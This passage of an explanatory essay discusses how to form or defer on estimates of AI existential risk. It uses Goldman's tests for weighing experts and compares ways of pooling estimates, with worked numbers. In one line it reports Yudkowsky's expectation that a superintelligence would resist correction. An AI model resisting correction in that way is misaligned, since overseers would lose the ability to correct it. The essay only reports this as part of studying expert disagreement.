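Nanda's own advice is also to talk to lots of researchers and absorb their views, but he asks them why their research would reduce the risk and where they disagree with others. He then explains their answers back to them until they agree that he has understood. After doing this with several people, he can compare their models and drop the parts he doesn't believe. This is much better than collecting conclusions, but it won't reveal an assumption that all the researchers share.

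### Testing whether a view is your own

People can't easily tell how their own estimate would have changed if an expert had given a different number, but there are some practical checks. Nadia can start by asking what would change her estimate. For the step she researched, she might lower her 50% to 30% if companies caught and fixed dangerous behaviour in several new models in a row, which would reduce her p(doom) from 38% to 23%. If she would change her 90% for dangerous goals only because the podcast guest changed his mind, she is still deferring to him on that step. Benson-Tilsen also suggests that people may be deferring if they can't easily think of the arguments for a claim, their doubts about the evidence, or what the world would look like if the claim were false.

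Next, she can try to explain the best case against her view well enough that people who believe it would accept her version. Nanda thinks being able to do this is more valuable than deciding how far you agree with someone. He suggests writing a summary after a conversation and sending it to the other person for corrections. Nadia could do this with somebody who thinks the risk is close to zero. A person who shares LeCun's view should be able to explain why Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to resist correction, without making him sound silly. People who can do this understand the disagreement, though they may still have borrowed their numbers.

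Finally, Nadia can say which inputs she borrowed. Shah thinks a good measure of how detailed an inside view is would be how far you can keep splitting claims before you have to defer. Nadia can go several levels down on the third step, but for the others she has only the podcast. She might say, "38%, but I only looked into whether people would correct the system in time, and the rest comes from one interview." In *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models*, Buck Shlegeris argues for a culture in which people can act on arguments without checking every step, and can say that a step confuses them without seeming to rebel against the conclusion. He also doesn't want anyone to feel like "a chump" for believing something because people they trust believe it.

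A person could memorise Carlsmith's whole report and do well on Shah's measure, so it also helps to ask why they split the question that way. Shah says that finding good steps is one of the hardest parts, and that a beginner's first attempts will be bad and change over time. If Nadia can split the risk in a second way and explain why the two answers differ, she probably understands more than the podcast told her. She could still be wrong, because even a crank may have borrowed nothing and know exactly what would change their mind.

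### Most people don't have the time

All of this takes far more work than most people can put in. Nanda compares forming an inside view to doing a PhD, which takes three to six years and usually covers a much narrower question than whether AI threatens humanity. After more than a year of full-time safety research, he was still very confused. Another person who tried wrote a personal account titled *How I failed to form views on AI safety*. A commenter on *Large epistemological concerns I should maybe have about EA*, wanting to reassure anyone who feels bad about deferring, points out that even very smart people can't have well-thought-out views on everything important.

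Nanda largely accepts this. He gives people who find the process too stressful "full permission" to forget about it, and says that engineers, research assistants and operations staff can do great work without an inside view. He defers a lot when making his own big decisions.

Savoie thinks the right amount of deference depends on how much someone knows and how much time they plan to spend. In one of his examples, John has read a single book on effective altruism and has a career he wants to keep. He gives 10% of his income to charities recommended by GiveWell, which researches where donations do the most good. Savoie thinks this is ideal. Sally has spent several hundred hours on the subject, works at an effective altruist organisation and knows of unusual projects that most people in the movement have missed. She investigates a couple of them, then divides her donation evenly among the movement's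 funds because the fund managers have more experience. Savoie considers this a loss, because she could have found something the managers had overlooked.

By the same reasoning, a nurse who has read two articles about AI can sensibly say "about 5%, because that was the median in a survey of researchers", while someone about to leave medicine for AI safety should look into the arguments. Savoie adds that looking into a question means reading the original sources and their best critics. Asking the local group's leader whether GiveWell is right is "a different deferral", and so is asking a course leader whether the podcast guest is right.

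Stefan Schubert replied to Savoie that most people give their own beliefs too much weight, and that many effective altruists still defer too little. He often wishes critics of a long-standing practice would first consider that other people have thought about it more than they have. Daniel Kokotajlo, though he is one of the forecasters people defer to most, thought effective altruists should defer less on average, and was particularly frustrated by how much they deferred on AI timelines. Schubert admitted that he couldn't prove his case with examples, because people who disagree about what is effective will also disagree about who should have deferred. Proving it is even harder for p(doom), since nobody can yet check who was right.

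The objection seems correct for people who only want an accurate number. Their own estimate would probably be no better than that of a well-chosen expert or survey, and they lose little by deferring as long as they say so. The objection is much weaker for researchers, who need to understand a problem to make progress on it, and for people who can't stay motivated by someone else's reasons. It is also possible to form a partial inside view. Nanda suggests taking five minutes to split one claim into smaller ones, or an hour to write down the case for working on AI safety and every objection you can think of. An hour probably won't make anyone's p(doom) much more accurate, but it is enough time for Nadia to notice that three of her four numbers came from the same interview.

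People considering a career change can also learn by trying the work. Nanda took a year out after university and did three AI safety internships, knowing that he could go back to finance if they went badly. He thinks views develop mostly through doing things and talking to people, not through months of solitary thought. Shah, however, says he formed his views more or less by locking himself in his room for months, reading what others had written and thinking about it, with occasional conversations with other graduate students.

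## Weighing experts who disagree when one cannot judge the arguments

Someone who defers to experts on p(doom) still has to choose whom to follow, and the experts range from LeCun to Yudkowsky. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson can reasonably trust one expert over another without becoming an expert too. He listed five kinds of evidence that might help: the arguments the experts exchange, how many other experts agree with each of them, what qualified people think of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records. All five are less useful for AI risk than for choosing a doctor or a car mechanic.

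### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Petra, a teacher, watches a long debate between a researcher who expects doom and one who doesn't. Many of their claims are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning a layperson can't check them. She can't tell whether a certain training method would make a model deceptive, or how much that would matter if it did. But she can notice that one researcher answers every objection while the other repeatedly fails to. Goldman thinks this is some evidence of greater expertise. Quick, smooth replies are weaker evidence, because people can rehearse them.

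In debates about AI risk, even an objection that goes unanswered can mislead listeners about who is right. Most of the AI experts Field surveyed knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence. A machine learning professor who first hears of the idea during a debate will probably struggle against someone who has spent years defending it, but the professor could still be right about the risk.

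Petra might instead count how many experts are on each side. Goldman warns that a smaller group can deserve more trust than a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent. For example, he wouldn't tell a layperson to believe creationists over evolutionary scientists even if there were more creationists. Most machine learning researchers give fairly low doom estimates, but many have never studied the question. The people with very high estimates have often studied it for years, though many learned about it from each other.

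Credentials don't settle the disagreement either. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and their doom estimates range from below 0.01% to about 20%. A degree or a prize shows that other experts think someone has mastered the methods of their field. These three have mastered neural networks, but there is no comparable credential for forecasting extinction.

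Experts' interests are easier for a layperson to discover, and they can matter a lot. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The Simon Fraser University chart of doom estimates flags people who build AI systems, and describes the flag as "an observation about professional constraints, not an accusation of dishonesty".

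With AI, however, it is hard to tell which way experts' interests bias them. A chief executive might play down the danger to avoid regulation, or play it up because a dangerous product sounds powerful. Safety nonprofits depend on donors who are worried about AI, and the chart does not flag this. Goldman points out that a whole research community can exaggerate its findings to attract funding, and outsiders have trouble detecting it.

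Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of all. A layperson can use them because many esoteric claims become easy to check later. Few people can work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there can look up. Nobody could confirm a prediction of extinction in this way, and survival tells us surprisingly little. The AI specialists in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament put extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%. If humanity is still here in 2100, that will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only

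(1 − 0.0038) / (1 − 0.03) ≈ 1.03

A person who had trusted the two groups equally would then trust the superforecasters 50.7% to 49.3%.

Forecasts about smaller things are the only real alternative. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, on subjects such as AI benchmarks, nuclear weapons and renewable energy. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute hoped to learn whether people who are good at short-term forecasts see the long-term risks differently. But Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, so Petra can't use this record to choose between 3% and 0.38%.

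*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* questions whether checking up on experts in this way reliably gives laypeople better justified views. That scepticism seems right for p(doom) if the aim is to find the one expert to trust. The checks are more useful for ruling people out, such as a commentator who knows nothing about AI or a lobbyist who hides a client. Petra will still have several serious candidates left who disagree enormously.

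### Who counts as an expert on extinction?

Goldman defines an expert as someone who knows many truths about a subject and can use them to answer new questions. Nobody can show that they meet this standard for human extinction from AI. Goldman also allows a weaker sense, in which an expert knows the existing evidence and what leading researchers make of it, but may be wrong about the main question. Many AI safety researchers are experts in this weaker sense.

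Other groups know different things. Machine learning researchers understand how the systems work, good forecasters are practised at turning mixed evidence into probabilities, and company heads have seen models that the public hasn't. Levy thinks even experts should dissent only within their narrow area of competence and mostly trust other people outside it. An estimate of extinction depends both on whether a training method will keep working on larger models and on whether governments would shut down a dangerous model. A machine learning researcher can speak with authority about the first question but not the second.

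Petra could ask each group only about the part it knows best and multiply the answers, as Carlsmith did with his six steps. But the steps depend on each other. A forecaster's view of how governments would react may assume slow progress in AI, while the company head whose timeline Petra uses expects very fast progress.

Field's survey shows how much average expert opinion can depend on who is in the sample. Respondents rated the claim that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Industry professionals averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. Safety researchers made up only 9% of the sample, so the overall average was 3.13, slightly on the side of agreement. If the survey had included only academics and safety researchers, weighted equally, the average would have been 2.42, and the result could have been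 reported as experts rejecting the claim.

### Three ways to pool five estimates

If Petra can't choose one expert, she can combine the estimates of several. Suppose five experts seem equally credible to her, and they put the probability of doom at 95%, 50%, 10%, 1% and 0.1%.

The mean is the sum of the estimates divided by how many there are, in this case 31%. The median is the middle estimate, 10%. The geometric mean of odds takes a little more work. She first turns each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), so that 95% becomes 19 and 10% becomes 1/9. She then multiplies the five odds together and takes the fifth root:

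(19 × 1 × 1/9 × 1/99 × 1/999)^(1/5) ≈ 0.116

Finally, she converts the result back into a probability of 0.116 / 1.116, or 10.4%. The table shows how each number changes with the estimates.

| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, 50%, 10%, 1%, 0.1% | 31% | 10% | 10.4% |
| The 0.1% becomes 0.001% | 31% | 10% | 4.4% |
| The original five and two people who copied the 95% | 49% | 50% | 33% |
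| The original five and two people who copied the 0.1% | 22% | 1% | 2.9% |

The two highest estimates contribute 29 of the mean's 31 percentage points, so the mean barely changes if the most optimistic expert says one in a hundred thousand instead of one in a thousand. The same change more than halves the geometric mean of odds. This sensitivity is an advantage if the expert has good reasons for the lower estimate, but a drawback if they chose it without much thought.

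A single estimate of 0% makes the geometric mean of odds zero, whatever everyone else says. Seven of the superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament gave exactly 0% for extinction from AI by 2100. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives LeCun's estimate as 0% in the text but as below 0.01% in a table. If Petra added LeCun to her five experts, the geometric mean would depend on which figure she used.

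Elkin and Pettigrew's *Opinion Pooling* surveys the philosophical work on these rules and concludes that no rule suits every occasion. The mean makes sense if Petra thinks that exactly one expert has the right model of the world and she has no idea which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the mean with a similar case, in which one expert says 10%, another says 1%, and you don't know whom to trust. The mean is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. The case for the geometric mean is stronger when each expert has already weighed the different models and gives an overall judgement.

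Sometimes no average of people's estimates gives the right answer. In an example from the philosopher Toby Ord, three players each get one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. Two players look at their own cards and tell you privately that the third has a 50% chance of winning. Neither can have the king, since a player with the king would have said 0%. The third player must have it and is certain to win, but any average of the two estimates is 50%. To combine opinions properly, you need to know what evidence is behind them.

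### Discounting copied opinions

Two copies of the 95% estimate raise all three numbers in the table. The median rises the most, from 10% to 50%, even though people often recommend it because one extreme estimate can't move it far.

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, and uses probability theory to show that the followers add no evidence. To see how this works, suppose Petra starts at 50% on the claim that advanced AI will be very hard to control. An expert would believe the claim with a probability of 80% if it were true and 20% if it were false. On learning that the expert does believe it, she should multiply her odds by 80/20, or 4, and move to 80%. If a second expert agrees, she should multiply her odds again by

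P(second agrees | first believes it, and it is true) / P(second agrees | first believes it, and it is false)

| How the second expert forms a view | Agrees if the claim is true | Agrees if it is false | Factor | Petra's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always copies the first | 100% | 100% | 1 | 80% |
| Copies the first 40% of the time, whatever the truth | 40% | 40% | 1 | 80% |
| Starts from the first expert's view but catches some mistakes | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 86% |
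| Works independently | 80% | 20% | 4 | 94% |

An expert can therefore disagree with the guru more often than not and still add no evidence when they agree. Their agreement adds evidence only if they would have been less likely to agree had the guru been wrong. Someone who reads Yudkowsky's arguments, looks hard for objections he missed and finds that those objections fail has added evidence, even though the arguments came from him.

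Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that the formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. A follower can add evidence by choosing the guru well. Petra learns something about Bengio's judgement if an experienced researcher adopts his 20% after working with him for years, but she learns almost nothing from a newcomer who adopts 95% because Yudkowsky was the first person they read.

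If two people tell Petra that they simply took the 95% from the same expert, she should count all three as one opinion, and she is back to 31%, 10% and 10.4%. Partial copying is harder to deal with. Statisticians have a formula for n equally reliable opinions whose errors are correlated, where the correlation r runs from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). Together they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

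independent opinions. With r = 0.5, the three people who say 95% count as 1.5 people. The mean becomes 37%, the median stays at 10%, and the geometric mean of odds is 16%. With the same correlation, even a thousand people who say 95% count as only about two.

Nobody knows the right value of r for doom estimates, because nobody can observe the errors. It probably isn't zero even among people who have never met, since, as Goldman notes, two experts in the same field have often learned from the same third person. Petra could try a few values and see how much her answer changes. She should do the same for a group of sceptical engineers who all got their estimate of "practically zero" from LeCun.

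### Which rule forecasts best

Researchers have compared pooling rules on questions with known answers. Satopää and colleagues (2014) used forecasts from about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds was more accurate than the mean or the median, and more accurate still when they "extremised" it by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1, which pushes the result away from 50%. Extremising helps when forecasters are too cautious. But in an older experiment, in which 11 groups of four people answered trivia questions, the mean and the geometric mean of odds performed similarly. The individual answers were all between 5% and 95%, a range in which the rules usually give similar results.

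A user of the Effective Altruism Forum ran the comparison on 847 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The table gives Brier scores, which are the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% would score 0.25.

| | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasts count equally | 0.138 | 0.134 | 0.130 |
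| Recent forecasts count more | 0.122 | 0.121 | 0.116 |

The geometric mean of odds again performed best, but giving more weight to recent forecasts helped more than changing the averaging rule. If this also applies to doom estimates, Petra should care more about having an expert's latest number than about which average to use.

There are good reasons to doubt that these results carry over to extinction. They come from questions that somebody could eventually answer, and forecasters had answered many similar ones before. For p(doom), as *The Economics of p(doom)* points out, there are no precedents or even close analogies. The rules also differ most when some estimates are tiny, and tiny estimates are very hard to test. A forecaster who says 0.1% on a thousand questions expects only one of the events to happen, so it takes thousands of questions to tell good forecasts of 0.1% from good forecasts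 of 0.001%.

Extremising is a particular problem because the right amount can change. Metaculus users were once underconfident but became much better calibrated, so a correction that suited their early forecasts would have been too strong for the later ones. Raising Petra's pooled odds to the power of 1.5 would lower her estimate from 10.4% to 3.8%, but without any past extinctions to check against, she can't know whether 1.5 is the right power.

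The most accurate rule isn't always the best one for making decisions, either. In another of Ord's examples, you choose between a prize worth 10 and a gamble that pays 500 if it succeeds. One expert gives the gamble a 10% chance of success and another gives it 0.1%. The gamble is worth about 25 if you take the mean of the two probabilities, and about 5 if you use the geometric mean of odds. Ord thinks you should gamble, because there is a serious possibility that the first expert is right, and the second expert's much lower estimate shouldn't be able to cancel that out.

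Taking the mean of the probabilities can mislead too. If the same two percentages, 10% and 0.1%, are the yearly chance that an institution collapses, the first expert expects it to last about 10 years and the second about 1,000. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.05% a year, which implies a lifetime of about 20 years, whereas averaging the lifetimes gives 505 years. Ord recommends working out the consequences of each expert's view and then averaging those, which also avoids the mistake in Ngo's example of the new business plan.

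### What a pooled number hides

Doom estimates don't all refer to the same event or period, so an average of them may not be the probability of any particular event. Petra can partly avoid this problem by pooling only answers to the same question, which is the main advantage of surveys over lists of famous people's numbers.

Different definitions probably don't explain most of the disagreement, though. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sorts the points on which people's reasoning about AI risk diverges. For existential risk, definitions account for only about 4% of the root disagreements, compared with 40% for beliefs about what causes what and 26% for forecasts. Changes in wording can also make little difference. When the 2023 survey asked AI researchers about extinction within 100 years, the mean was 14.4%, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, compared with 16.2% for the version without a deadline.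 But these researchers were answering carefully written questions, and a podcast guest who gives a number offhand may not have a particular definition in mind.

Definitions can change the pooled estimate even when two experts agree on the total probability of doom. Elkin and Pettigrew show that the geometric method's result depends on how you divide up the possible outcomes. Suppose two experts both put doom at 20%. One splits it into 18% for extinction and 2% for permanent disempowerment, and the other does the reverse. If Petra pools "doom" and "no doom", she gets 20% for doom. If she pools the three outcomes separately, extinction and disempowerment each get √(0.18 × 0.02), or 0.06, and no doom gets 0.8. These add up to 0.92, so she divides each by 0.92 to make them add up to 1, and her total for doom is about 13%. The arithmetic mean gives 20% whether she pools two outcomes or three.

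A more serious objection is that the answer depends largely on who is polled. The superforecasters' median was 0.38% and the AI researchers' was 5%, while 59 attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who work on such risks, gave a median of 25%. The questions weren't identical, but the highest of these medians is about 65 times the lowest. By comparison, switching from the median to the mean of the 2023 survey changes the answer by a factor of about three. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* shows that the range widens further when the people polled have come to hear about AI doom.

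Company heads make the choice harder still. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of its panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' claims about imminent superintelligence. Petra might have left the leaders out for this reason, but the panel's median expert also gave only a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, and Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's system had solved one. This supports people who expected fast progress, although it is little evidence of whether the result will be a catastrophe.

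Petra can't avoid choosing a pool, but she can choose it before she looks at the numbers and say what she chose. She can also report several pools separately. If she merges them, she might follow Trammell and give more weight to groups whose members changed their minds through research.

### A range, and the decisions inside it

Pooling can produce an interval instead of a single number. In methods that Elkin and Pettigrew describe, if one person says 20% and another says 40%, the group's opinion is "20% to 40%". For Petra's experts, the interval is 0.1% to 95%, which accurately reflects their disagreement but isn't much use.

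She can get a narrower range by looking only at the pooled results she finds defensible. Suppose she can't tell whether the two extra people she found who say 95% copied that figure, and she isn't sure whether the most optimistic expert said 0.1% or 0.001%. Across the three rules, her results run from 4.4% to 50%. She might tell a friend, "Somewhere between 4% and 50%, depending on whose estimates I count and how I combine them."

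She can then ask which of her decisions would change within that range. For example, she may be deciding whether to write to her representative in support of independent safety tests for AI models. This takes an hour, and she thinks it would be worth it even if the risk were 0.1%, so she can write the letter without settling her p(doom). The letter also has benefits that don't depend on extinction. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, both experts and superforecasters thought that a major AI-driven harm event was more likely than not by 2050.

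Another decision is whether to stop paying into her pension, as Soares did. Suppose a dollar would be worth 1.5 times as much to her in retirement as it is today, and p is the chance that doom comes before she retires. Saving is better as long as

1.5 × (1 − p) > 1

which is true when p is below about 33%. Her range includes 33%, so this decision does depend on the estimate. It depends especially on the two people who say 95%, because without them none of her pooled results is higher than 31%. If she asks them and they admit to copying, she should keep saving. She should probably keep saving anyway if the experts' figures have no deadline, since some of the doom they expect would come after she retires.

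She is considering leaving teaching for a job in AI safety, and has worked out that the move would be worth it if the risk is above 5%. With the copied estimates removed, the only result below 5% is the geometric mean of odds, and only if the most optimistic expert really meant 0.001%. Before she gives up her job, she could write to that expert and ask whether that figure is right.
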